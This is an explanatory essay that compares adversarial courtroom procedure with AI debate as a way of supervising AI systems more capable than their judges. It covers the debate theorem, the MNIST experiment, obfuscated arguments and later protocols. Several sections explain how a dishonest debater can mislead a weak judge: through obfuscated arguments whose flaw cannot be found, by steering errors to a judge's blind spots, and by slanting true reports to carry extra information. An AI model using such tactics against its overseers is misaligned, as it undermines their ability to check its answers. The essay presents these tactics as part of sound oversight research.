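Cheryl Boudreau and Mathew McCubbins studied disputes in which both experts knew the answer and the jurors didn't. In a 2008 article they reported that competition between two experts led them to tell the truth often enough for jurors to make better decisions. The experts were more honest than theory predicts. In theory, an expert paid to support one answer should do so whether or not it is correct, and jurors should ignore both experts. Both the experts' honesty and the jurors' decisions improved further when the researchers introduced a penalty for lying, or a chance that someone would check the experts' statements. Letting the experts give reasons for their answers had a similar effect.

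A 2009 follow-up article compared more and less sophisticated jurors. Competition alone did not bring the less sophisticated jurors up to the level of the others, but adding a penalty for lying or a threat of checking did.

Real courts have a weaker version of these rules. Perjury is a crime, but an expert who slants her opinion seldom commits it, and the court may have no independent way to check what she says. The result is therefore more encouraging for disputes about verifiable facts, such as the contents of a bank account, than for disputes about professional judgement.

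### The greatest engine for discovering truth

Lawyers in adversarial trials check what witnesses say through cross-examination, which the American scholar John Henry Wigmore called "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". People quote this far more often than his warning soon after it that a lawyer can also make the truth look like falsehood. *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2026) sets out both, along with John Langbein's judgment that Wigmore's praise is "nothing more than an article of faith".

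Continental lawyers have been less impressed by cross-examination. Germany's 1877 code of criminal procedure allowed it because reformers admired English trials, but Damaška found that courts did not use the provision. He also mentions a Croatian court that let the parties examine witnesses in the 1960s, after its chief justice returned enthusiastic from America. The experiment was badly prepared and failed badly. Neither case shows whether cross-examination finds the truth, since courts may reject a useful method just for being unfamiliar.

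Psychologists have tested whether cross-examination makes witnesses more accurate. In a 2003 experiment by Rachel Zajac and Harlene Hayne, five- and six-year-olds took part in a staged event and later answered questions about it. When an interviewer then challenged their answers in the style of a cross-examiner, many children changed them, whether or not they had been right. In a second experiment, published in 2006, nine- and ten-year-olds also became less accurate.

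Tim Valentine and Katie Maras ran a similar study with adults in 2011. Their participants watched a film of a theft and discussed it with someone who had seen a slightly different version. Under cross-examination four weeks later, they changed many answers, including correct ones, and became less accurate overall.

To see why accuracy falls, suppose a witness answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Cross-examination then leads her to change 30% of her right answers to wrong ones and 30% of her wrong answers to right ones. She loses 24 right answers and gains 6, which leaves her with 62. Cross-examination would make her more accurate only if it were more than four times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one.

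However, these experiments measured what witnesses say, and a jury can allow for the pressure witnesses are under. Cross-examination could make every witness less accurate and still help jurors, if dishonest witnesses falter more obviously than honest ones. The threat of cross-examination may also prevent lies. Posner thought its main social value was deterring some witnesses from testifying at all and others from testifying falsely. Experiments in which everyone has to testify and nobody has a reason to lie can't measure that benefit.

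Fluet and Lanzi's model covers part of this gap, because its witnesses can gain from hiding evidence. Two parties search for documents, and there are either one or two to find, with equal probability. The first points to the right side 70% of the time, and the second, if it exists, always does. Neither party can forge a document, but a plaintiff who finds both can hide the second if it destroys his claim, and show only the first. If the defendant has the second document, he will produce it. If not, he can cross-examine the plaintiff to suggest that the plaintiff is hiding something.

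In one numerical example, the court decides correctly 76.8% of the time without cross-examination and 73.7% of the time with it. To see why cross-examination doesn't help, suppose there are 1,000 cases in which the plaintiff has found the evidence. In about 300, he shows only the first document and the defendant has no answer to it. About 250 of these plaintiffs have nothing more to show, and about 52 are hiding the second document.

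Cross-examination makes 110 of the honest plaintiffs and 44 of the others look evasive. Half of these 154 plaintiffs deserve to win, so ruling against them all is no more accurate than ruling for them all. The cross-examiner has chosen questions that make as many plaintiffs as possible look evasive while the judge still takes the result seriously. The prosecutor in Gentzkow and Kamenica's example does the same by choosing a test that flags as many innocent people as guilty ones.

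By itself, this only replaces one kind of mistake with another. Accuracy falls because both sides also search less. The defendant finds the evidence 31% of the time, down from 50%, because he can rely on cross-examination, and the plaintiff searches a little less because he is less likely to win.

The remedy is re-examination, in which the witness's own lawyer asks the question that the cross-examiner deliberately avoided. Only about 12 of the honest plaintiffs and 24 of the others then look evasive, and 28 of those 36 deserve to lose. The court is right 77.4% of the time, slightly more often than with no questioning. In another version of the example, where the available questions raise suspicion more easily than they remove it, re-examination only partly restores accuracy, from 71.7% with cross-examination alone to 76.0% with both. The court would do better there with no questioning.

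In the model, the judge works out these odds perfectly and witnesses answer every question truthfully, so it doesn't cover the frightened child who agrees with the lawyer. Fluet and Lanzi find that cross-examination followed by re-examination produces the same information as neutral questioning by a judge who could ask the same questions. If so, partisan questioning has no advantage over the inquisitorial kind unless lawyers think of better questions than judges do. They may well do so, because they know the case better and care more about the result.

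### Better lawyers, better verdicts for the client

Each of these arguments assumes that the two sides are about equally well represented. *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (2022) points out that in a US criminal case, only the defence lawyer has a duty to test and challenge the prosecution's evidence. If she does this badly, the evidence may go untested.

David Abrams and other economists have long suspected that the quality of the lawyer affects the outcome, but this is hard to measure because defendants with strong cases may attract better lawyers. James Anderson and Paul Heaton avoided this problem in a 2012 study of murder cases in Philadelphia, where the city assigned about one in five poor defendants to public defenders and the rest to court-appointed private lawyers. The assignment was effectively random, so the two groups should have been equally guilty on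 average.

The public defenders' clients were 19% less likely than the appointed lawyers' clients to be convicted of murder and 62% less likely to get a life sentence, and their expected time in prison was 24% shorter. Judges and lawyers told the researchers that the appointed lawyers had less opportunity and incentive to prepare their cases.

Suppose courts convicted 50 of every 100 clients of appointed lawyers and 40 of every 100 clients of public defenders. Since the same number in each group should be guilty, at least 10 of the 200 verdicts must be wrong. The study can't show which ones. The public defenders may have saved innocent people, helped guilty ones escape, or both. Some of the difference also concerns which crime the defendant committed. Anderson and Heaton found no difference in the total number of charges on which courts convicted defendants, so better lawyers may often have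 secured a conviction for a lesser offence instead of murder.

Verdicts varied with the lawyer even though the facts of the cases were the same on average, which is a serious problem for anyone who expects an adversarial trial to reward the truth. Truth may still have an advantage, because a guilty client of a good lawyer may do worse than an innocent client of the same lawyer. But a difference in preparation evidently outweighs that advantage in many cases.

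In Demougin and Deffains's model (*The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, 2008), adversarial trials achieve any given level of justice at a lower cost to society. However, what the parties can spend on investigation depends mainly on their wealth, so the outcomes may be very unequal. An inquisitorial system may be better because it lets the state decide how much to spend on every case.

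A state could also keep the adversarial trial and pay for good lawyers on both sides, roughly as Philadelphia did for one murder defendant in five. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) notes that AI debate avoids this expense because the same model can argue both sides.

### Fairer, but less truthful

In *The Truth-Justice Tradeoff*, Sevier (2014) asked people to rate how much truth and justice the adversarial and inquisitorial systems produce in civil and criminal disputes. They thought the adversarial system produced more justice than truth, and the inquisitorial system more truth than justice. They also rated the adversarial system higher than the inquisitorial system on justice and lower on truth.

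Thibaut and Walker had predicted this in 1978. On their theory, people with conflicting interests care most about having a say, so they want to control their own evidence. When the aim is to find out what happened, it is better for someone neutral to control it. Letting the parties control the evidence can therefore make adversarial procedure seem fairer and less reliable.

Latour (1978), in *Determinants of Participant and Observer Satisfaction*, tried to isolate what people like about adversarial procedure. He put 99 male students, who believed they were innocent, through one of four kinds of trial. The first had a single neutral investigator. The second added another attorney, the third also put an attorney on the defendant's side, and the fourth also let the defendant choose that attorney. Only defendants with all three additions were significantly more satisfied than those with the single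 investigator. Among 124 observers, only the number of attorneys made a significant difference. The chance to present evidence seemed to explain much of both groups' reactions.

Crombag (2003), in *Adversarial or Inquisitorial*, reports that experimental subjects given a choice have invariably preferred adversarial procedures, whichever system they were used to at home. *From Inquisitorial to Adversarial* (2025) proposes a practical use for this preference on online platforms, which usually handle complaints about abusive users in an inquisitorial way, with moderators investigating and deciding. The paper explores giving the people involved a larger part in making their case.

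The people who gave these ratings had no way to know which verdicts were correct, so the ratings don't measure accuracy. In Sevier's second study, who won a dispute strongly affected how much truth and justice litigants thought the adversarial system had provided, but did not affect their view of the inquisitorial system. This is perhaps because litigants who lose an adversarial trial can blame a difference in the lawyers' skill, and they may be right.

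## Whether lying is harder than refuting a lie: the theory of AI debate

AI debate can match the two sides more evenly than a court can, because a system can argue against a copy of itself. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) and proved that, under certain assumptions, the debater with the true answer can always win.

### Supervising a system that knows more than its judge

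People can train an AI system for some tasks by showing it what to do, as when they label photographs. For others, they can only judge the result. Few people could work out how to move a simulated robot's joints to make it do a backflip, but anyone can see whether it has done one. In the hardest tasks, people can't reliably judge the result either. If a system designs a bridge with a subtle flaw, most people won't notice it.

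A second system could point out the flaw. But most people won't know whether the flaw is real, so the first system needs a chance to reply, and the second a chance to respond. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving recalls that adding explanations of explanations seemed ridiculous to him until he saw the success of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. If each system looks for flaws in the other's last explanation, the process is a two-player game, and AI systems had become very good at learning such games by playing against themselves.

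The rules of the game are as follows:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the debate and decides who said the most useful true things.
5. One debater wins and the other loses, and training rewards each for winning.

Each debater chooses the answer it defends, unlike a barrister, who argues a side someone else chose. After training, the developers can skip the debate and use the first answer, because a system that has learned to win debates should open with the answer it can best defend.

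The proposal depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They add that whether this is true in any particular setting is an empirical question.

The claim and Brandolini's law could both be true, though they sound like opposites. A talk-show guest can drop a claim and move on, but in AI debate the judge should vote against any debater caught in a lie, so an opponent has to refute only one false statement. Making 60 claims, as in a Gish gallop, gives the opponent 60 chances to win.

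This rule is hard to apply to human debaters. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* did not impose it, because even good debaters sometimes misread the source and a judge can't always tell whether someone lied. The rule also suits arguments built on many weak pieces of evidence less well than others. If a detective has five independent clues that each point weakly to the same suspect, discrediting one leaves the other four. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak clue only if the debater overstated it. They concede that people often judge this kind of argument badly.

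### How one line of argument can stand for all of them

Suppose you are choosing between 50 holiday destinations and can compare any two of them. On your own, you would need 49 comparisons to find the best. With two debaters who know your tastes, you need only one. If Alice names the second-best place, Bob will name the best and win, so Alice has to start with the best. You can ignore the other 48 places because Bob would have named any that were better than Alice's choice.

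Comparisons can go wrong when you don't know all the relevant facts. In an example from Irving and colleagues, two debaters argue about where you should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali is warmer, so Bob seems to have won. Alice replies that your passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and now Alaska seems better. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. You could have felt sure at any of these points, so the debate continues until one debater has nothing left to say that would change your mind, and resigns.

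If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because Bali was already a good enough answer to Alaska. This rule gives each debater a reason to start with the best answer, though people planning a real holiday would find it absurd, since they learn from each other and change their minds.

If a debater has ten sensible things to say at each turn, a debate of six statements can go a million different ways. The full justification for an answer is this whole tree of arguments and replies, but the judge follows only one path through it. One path is enough if both sides argue as well as possible, because each will choose its strongest reply, and if that fails, the others would have failed too. Similarly, a beginner can't tell whether a professional's opening move in Go was good, but can count the score at the end of a game between two strong players.

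The argument depends on both debaters being skilled. If Bob doesn't know about expedited passports, you will go to Alaska.

### Counting primes

There are six prime numbers from 1 to 16: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven. She then has to say how many there are in each half of the range, and Bob chooses which half to argue about. Her two figures must add up to seven, or the judge will spot the mistake, so at least one of them must be wrong. Bob knows the right figures, so he chooses a half where hers is wrong.

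| Range in dispute | Alice's claim | True number | How Alice splits it | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13 to 16 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15 to 16 | 1 | 0 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

After four halvings, Alice has to claim that 15 is prime. The judge can check that 15 is 3 times 5, so Bob wins. Wherever Alice had put her error, Bob would have forced her into a false claim about a single number. If she had given the correct count of six, she could have given the true figure at every halving, and Bob would have had no false claim to challenge.

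Alice, the liar, has to give two new figures at every turn, while Bob only has to point to the one he disputes. Doubling the range adds one turn, so 20 halvings are enough for the primes up to about a million. The judge only has to check some additions and, at the end, test whether one number is prime.

### What a weak judge can decide

The theorem generalises this example. Computer scientists classify yes-or-no questions by the resources it takes to answer them, and three of their classes matter here:

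- P contains the questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. One example is whether a given number is prime.
- NP contains the questions for which a "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. It may be very hard to find a route through 50 cities that is shorter than 3,000 miles, but if someone shows you one, you can easily add up the distances.
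- PSPACE contains the questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Questions about the number of primes in a range belong here, because a computer can test the numbers one by one and remember only the running total.

Every problem in P is also in NP, and every problem in NP is also in PSPACE. Most computer scientists think each class is larger than the one before, but nobody has proved it.

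Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program, *H*, that runs in polynomial time. On its own, *H* can decide the questions in P. If one advocate can show it a proof, it can decide those in NP, because the question becomes whether there is anything the advocate could say that would make *H* accept. With an opponent, the question is whether Alice can say something that *H* will still accept whatever Bob replies. Each further statement adds another "there is" (∃) or "for every" (∀):

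∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1

Here *q* is the question, *x*₀ and *x*₂ are Alice's statements, and *x*₁ is Bob's. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, a polynomial-time judge can decide any problem in PSPACE with the help of two debaters who argue perfectly.

The proof takes only a few lines because every question in PSPACE can be put in this form, which is a standard textbook result. The idea of all-powerful advocates persuading a weak judge goes back to 1981 work by Chandra and colleagues, according to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026).

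The judge doesn't have to read much of the debate either. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any question debate can decide in this sense, she needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. In one version, Alice writes out every step of a calculation and Bob points to a step he says is wrong. The judge reads which step he chose and checks it. If the calculation is a circuit of about a million logic gates, she reads 23 bits.

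For some questions, the judge may not need a second advocate. One advocate gets her only as far as NP if she listens without asking questions, but in 1992 Adi Shamir showed that a judge who can cross-question a single untrustworthy advocate, using some randomness, can also decide everything in PSPACE. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that this result fails when the answer depends on a black box, such as human judgment, which the judge can consult but not look inside. They show that she can still check such answers efficiently if two advocates compete. The case for having an opponent is therefore stronger for a question such as whether a contract is fair than for one in pure mathematics.

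### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, that the judge always answers the last small question correctly, and that she can check the statements that decide the debate.

The small example understates how much computing power the debaters need. Alice would have to calculate the number of primes below 10¹⁰⁰ to report it truthfully. The fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly as many steps as the square root of the range, or 10⁵⁰, which no computer could finish. Bob couldn't calculate the number either, so if Alice lied, he wouldn't know which half of the range to pick. Even with 16 numbers, if Alice overstates one half each time and Bob has to guess which, he will catch her in only one debate in 16 on average.

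So the proof doesn't cover debaters who are merely much cleverer than the judge. A liar like that may be able to use an obfuscated argument, whose flaw neither side can find. Later protocols, such as the one in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), reduce this problem for some arguments.

The judge has to be reliable everywhere, because the liar chooses where to put the error. Suppose the debate is about how many primes there are from 1 to 128, and the judge is right about every number except 91, which she thinks is prime. Alice can overstate the total by one and steer the error to 91 every time. The judge will then be wrong in every debate, even though she is right about 127 of the 128 numbers. Bob can correct her by pointing out that 91 is 7 times 13, provided he gets another turn and she is willing to do the multiplication.

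Irving and colleagues worry more about errors that argument can't correct, as when a liar opens with something the judge already believes. They suggest taking a majority vote of several judges, training people to judge better, or finding out which questions people judge badly. A debater might also correct a bias by pointing it out. In the 2019 interview, Irving mentions an experiment in which employers called back applicants with white-sounding names more often than applicants with identical résumés and black-sounding names. A debater could tell the judge to ignore the applicant's name.

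The judge doesn't always have to understand the subject. If Alice says that a proof thousands of pages long contains a mistake, she has to point to the first one, which commits her to accepting everything before it. Bob can then show that the disputed line follows from earlier ones. A judge who doesn't know what a blorp is can still see that if all blorps are glims and this is a blorp, then this is a glim. Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about this, and they say only experiments can show whether people judge such steps well enough.

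Their rules kept the judge silent until the end. In the AXRP podcast interview *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (2022), Irving says this was wrong because judges need to ask what a debater means, and to say what they currently think in case they have misunderstood.

Finally, a debate needs something the judge can check. Two people can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody can show the coin. In 2019 Irving described a debate about whether quantum computers can solve every problem in NP, with a judge who didn't know the field. A debater who gives a false definition of NP loses as soon as the opponent points to the correct one on Wikipedia. A subtler liar might claim that some algorithm solves these problems, and the opponent will then ask which one. If the liar invents an algorithm, the opponent can trace the mistake to a piece of algebra that the judge can check.

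But the liar may claim only that such an algorithm might exist. Irving thinks the liar would then probably lose. However, computer scientists have not proved that no such algorithm exists, so the opponent can't refute the claim and has to rely on the judge to give the liar no credit for a mere possibility.

### The experiment with handwritten digits

In 2018, language models were too weak to debate in words, so Irving and colleagues used images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a program trained to recognise a digit from six of its inked pixels, chosen at random. On its own, it was right 59.4% of the time.

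The researchers then had two debaters, who could see the whole image, take turns revealing pixels until the judge had seen six. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false digit it had to name in advance. Both searched for good moves in the same way, so neither was more skilful. The honest debater won an image only if it beat all nine possible lies, which it did on 88.9% of the images. When the judge saw only four pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%.

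OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a blog post about the paper, explains that an image is more likely to contain pixels that convincingly show the truth than pixels that convincingly support a lie. Aristotle made the same claim about the facts of a case.

The honest debater's success rate with six pixels also depended on the rules. It fell from 88.9% to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance and won whenever the judge guessed wrong. Under these rules, the honest debater succeeded 81.5% of the time going second and 67.4% going first, a gap that shrank to three percentage points when the liar had to name a digit.

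In most of the successful lies, the liar claimed the digit was an 8 or a 9. The debaters could reveal only ink, so the honest one couldn't show the judge the blank space that distinguishes a 5 from an 8. A format that doesn't let debaters show that something is missing helps a liar whose story includes everything true and adds something false.

In the first game, the debaters couldn't fake a pixel, and the judge was a program. In a second game, people argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. They could lie in words, but each could reveal one real pixel. If Alice says that a certain spot is the cat's green eye and Bob says it is a blade of grass, Alice can reply that grass would also be green just above or below the spot. OpenAI's staff played only informally and reported no figures, but they found that the honest player tended to win, even though they usually limited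 the judge's questions to give the liar a fair chance.

### What the researchers hoped would follow

Irving and colleagues hoped that, if lying is harder than refuting a lie, three other things would also be true:

1. In every Nash equilibrium of the game, both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on by changing only its own.
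2. Debaters that train by playing against themselves can get close to such an equilibrium and stay there.
3. At equilibrium, the debaters are about as capable as systems trained without any safety measures.

Even if lying is harder than refuting a lie, debate may not work in practice. Real systems will only approximate perfect play. Irving and colleagues hope that nearly perfect play is also honest, but admit that this hope is far from a solid argument. Training may also cycle. Two debaters might learn to be honest, forget how to catch lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to one that starts lying again. Finally, winning a debate may take more than knowing the answer, in which case developers may prefer less demanding methods. Irving and colleagues reply that we may not want to rely on answers that nobody can explain.

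In 2019 Irving said the method rested on large assumptions, and in 2022 he said it was still mostly uncertain whether it would work. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes how a developer might use debate to argue that a system is safe, and concludes that the argument is "not strong with current techniques".

Even honest debaters would have some freedom to influence the judge. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that several true arguments can support the same correct verdict. Asked which of two medicines works better, a debater could give the right answer but always choose the evidence that makes one manufacturer look bad. In their mathematical model, a debater slants its reports by amounts too small to affect its chance of winning. The slant conveys a little extra information in each round, and the total can grow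 in proportion to the number of rounds. As a partial remedy, the researchers let the opponent challenge small errors that persist over several rounds, though this makes more work for the judge.

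## False arguments whose flaw cannot be found

The theorem behind AI debate assumes that the honest debater can always find the false step in a dishonest argument. People often can't, and this proved to be a significant problem when a team at OpenAI tested the method with human debaters in 2019.

### How the problem came up

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates about puzzles from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky questions. One question is whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water, with or without a bubble. Two people who understood the physics argued for different answers, one honestly and one dishonestly, before a judge who found the question confusing. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more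 than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

Free-form debates didn't work reliably, even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Liars dodged questions by pretending not to understand or by asking their own, and judges lost track of who had answered what. The team therefore made debaters break their arguments into short claims and pick one to argue about next. Liars then exploited vague wording by claiming to have meant whatever suited them at the time. To expose contradictions, the team let each debater question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate. With human debaters, a teammate who had read only the earlier part could stand in for the copy.

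These rules made evasion harder, but Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* (2020) that a liar can often build an argument that both debaters know must contain a mistake, although neither can find it. They call this an obfuscated argument, and they could not fix the problem. As far as they could tell, a liar could build one for every physics question they had been studying.

### How to build one

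Suppose both debaters know that Smith missed a train, and the liar has to say that he caught it. She makes two claims:

- The train left late.
- If the train left late, Smith caught it.

Suppose the honest debater knows that Smith missed the train. The dishonest debater claims that the train left late, and that if it left late, Smith caught it. Together these claims imply that Smith caught the train. Neither debater knows whether it left late. If it did, the second claim is false, and if it left on time, the first is false. So the honest debater knows that one of the claims is false but has to guess which.

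The liar can defend each claim in the same way, using another fact that nobody knows. After ten rounds she has 1,024 small claims, exactly one of which is false, so any claim the honest debater challenges is almost certainly true. In the physics debates, the liar used a looser method. She picked a claim that would probably be true if her answer were right and had about an even chance of being true if her answer were wrong, then built on it.

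Barnes and Christiano also give the example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number formed by multiplying two primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime without revealing its factors, which nobody had found by 2020. A liar who says it is prime can choose a number X and claim that RSA-2048 has no factor below X and none above it, apart from 1 and itself. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but if he could reliably pick out a false one, he could find the factors. In the game about counting primes up to 16, Bob won because he knew the right figure for each half. Here the honest debater would have to guess right about a thousand times in a row.

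Barnes and Christiano don't think this lie would succeed. The honest debater could explain to the judge that factoring a huge number is much harder than finding a mistake in the proof that the test works, so his own failure to find a factor is weak evidence that none exists. They found no similar clue in the physics arguments.

### Why the honest debater can lose

Under the team's rules, an argument stands if the opponent can't show a flaw in it, so a false argument can stand if its flaw can't be found. Telling judges to distrust long arguments instead would not solve this problem, because honest arguments can also be long.

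Suppose an argument has 100 independent steps, each 99% likely to be right. The chance that they are all right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. But a critic cannot make a strong case against any single step, because the most they can honestly say is that it has a 1% chance of being wrong.

An honest debater may have to defend a true answer with a 100-step argument in which every step is right, but she is only 99% sure of each, and the liar insists that there must be a mistake somewhere. In an obfuscated argument of the same length, 99 steps are right and one is wrong. A judge who checks one random step will find nothing wrong with the honest argument and has only a 1% chance of finding the error in the obfuscated one. At one step per debate, the judge would need about 300 debates to have a 95% chance of catching the liar, so it would be quicker to check all 100 steps.

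The physics debates had the same difficulty. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of one honest argument and already had around 30 claims. On the basic claim the debaters disagreed about most, one was about 100% confident and the other about 96%, so a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater.

The honest debater may also have good reasons that she can't convey to the judge. A physicist may feel, after solving hundreds of problems, that the liar's approach is needlessly messy, but a judge without that experience can't check the feeling. Barnes and Christiano think experts are entitled to be 90% sure of many answers that they couldn't justify step by step to a layperson in a reasonable time.

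Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if checking random steps would expose a mistake. The argument must therefore be short, or robust enough that its conclusion fails only if many steps are wrong. If a false conclusion required at least a fifth of the steps to be wrong, 14 random checks would find a bad step about 95% of the time. But Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments of either kind.

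It isn't clear how often AI systems would use obfuscated arguments, and *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists the question as open. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect training to produce them in some settings, because they arose naturally among human debaters.

### Working through the whole argument

An obfuscated argument succeeds because the liar chooses an argument that the honest debater can't work through. Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2023, takes away that choice. The debaters argue about a fixed step-by-step procedure that the honest one can carry out in full. Suppose the procedure takes a million steps and Alice says that it ends in "yes". In a simplified version, the debate goes as follows:

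1. Alice writes down the state of the procedure at the halfway point, meaning everything it has stored by step 500,000.
2. Bob, who has carried out the procedure himself, compares this with his own record. If Alice's version is wrong, he chooses the first half to argue about. If it is right, he chooses the second half.
3. Alice writes down the state halfway through the chosen part, and Bob chooses again.
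4. After about 20 rounds, only one step is left, and the judge checks it.

Bob only has to find where Alice's record differs from his own, rather than a mistake in an argument she invented. For a procedure of *T* steps, the honest debater's work grows in proportion to *T* log *T*, which is not much more than the work of carrying out the procedure. He has the advantage even over a liar with unlimited computing power. Some steps may require human judgment, but the debate needs only a fixed number of these judgments however long the procedure is, and the people who make them may be inconsistent.

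The drawback is that the honest debater has to work through the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. For example, a system that wrote a computer program would have to explain every part fully enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that an AI may reach its answer by a short argument when the version a human can judge is too long for it to produce. If the human version were as long as the cube of the AI's, for instance, 1,000 steps would become a billion. Similarly, an argument six levels deep, in which each claim rests on ten others, would have a million claims at the bottom. Li and colleagues note that the judge would have to check only one of them, but the debaters' work would still grow with the size of the whole tree of claims.

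Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscated arguments by excluding questions whose full justification is too long to work through. Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed obfuscated arguments as a problem for future work when they presented the method.

### Putting probabilities on the parts

In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, nobody has to work through the whole argument or say where the mistake is. Alice, the prover, divides the claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each part is to be true:

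1. Alice gives an answer, and Bob says how likely it is to be right.
2. Alice divides the answer into a few smaller claims that would settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for these claims.
4. Alice picks a claim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 on that claim until they reach one simple enough for a human to judge.

Alice's first reward depends on how closely Bob's opening estimate agrees with her answer, so she gets little for a lie if Bob gives it a low probability. After that, she can gain only by correctly claiming that his probability is too high or too low. Her gain is proportional to the size of his error, and she loses if her claim is wrong.

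Suppose Alice's answer is false and rests on 100 claims, one of which is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob gives each claim a probability of 99%. Alice picks a claim at random, says that 99% is too high, and a human judges the claim. In 99 cases out of 100 the claim is true and she loses 0.01. In the other case it is false and she gains 0.99, so on average she gains nothing. If she says that 99% is too low, the gains and losses swap and again cancel out.

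Alice can also gain if Bob contradicts himself. If he gave each of the 100 claims a 99% probability and treated them as independent, he would imply a 37% chance that her answer was right, and she could point out that he had put it near zero. But the protocol lets Bob give probabilities for combinations of claims, so he can say that exactly one of the 100 is false and that he doesn't know which one. Each claim is then 99% likely to be true, and her answer is certainly wrong.

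If Alice knew which claim was false, a Bob of similar ability could usually work it out too, and would give that claim a low probability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove more generally that for any strategy Alice uses, there is a strategy for Bob that needs only moderately more computing power than hers and gives probabilities she can barely tell from the truth.

This result holds on average over many questions, so Alice may still win with a false answer to some of them. The researchers prove that a good strategy for Bob exists, but their method of constructing it can't be run, because every step requires the true answers. They also can't guarantee that training would find the strategy. Their bound on Bob's work rises with the number of claims he assesses at once, by a factor of 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten, so Alice would have to divide the 100 claims into small groups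 over several rounds.

### Sound arguments that the protocol rejects

A dishonest Bob can use the same trick against an honest Alice. Suppose all 100 of her claims are true and her answer depends on every one of them. Bob says that exactly one is false and that he doesn't know which. He is completely wrong about the answer, but the 99% probability he gives each claim is off by only one percentage point, so Alice gains just 0.01 by pointing to any of them.

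Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require Alice's argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if changing the probability of each part by at most ε never changes the probability of the conclusion by more than ρ × ε. In the 100-claim argument, a change of 0.01 in each part can move the conclusion's probability from 1 to 0, so ρ is 100.

Arguments from many pieces of evidence can be much more stable. Suppose the question is whether most studies of a drug show that it works, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to reverse the majority, so ρ is only 4. If Bob denies the conclusion, his estimate for at least one study must be off by about 25 percentage points, and Alice can gain by pointing to that study.

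Li and colleagues describe a much less stable argument. Alice says that most of the 99 papers on a question support some conclusion, and exactly 50 of them do. She is right, but misreading a single paper would reverse the majority, so ρ is 50. The protocol will reject her argument unless its designers allow very unstable arguments, which would make debate require much more computation. Alice can still win if she finds a stable argument for the same answer.

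Mathematical proofs have the same weakness, because one wrong line can invalidate them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future versions might have a computer check the mathematical parts and leave the less precise claims to debate.

The stability condition protects the honest estimator, but some honest provers will lose because their arguments are unstable. Instability doesn't help a false answer win. For a supervisor, rejecting a true answer is probably better than accepting a false one, though a method that rejected most true answers would not be much use.

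The main theorem in the first version of the paper contained an error, which came from defining stability as a limit on changes in the probability of each part given the answers to others. The corrected version, dated July 2026, limits changes in the probability of each part taken alone. These probabilities can differ greatly. If exactly one of 100 claims, chosen at random, is false, each claim taken alone is 99% likely to be true, but if the other 99 are known to be true, the last is certainly false. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and are now among the paper's authors.

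Chen, Li, Xun and Jonah Brown-Cohen have since designed a simpler protocol. Alice divides her claim into parts and says which are true. Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, and she loses if he is right. If he doesn't object, he picks a part at random, with odds that depend on how much each part matters, and the debate continues on that part.

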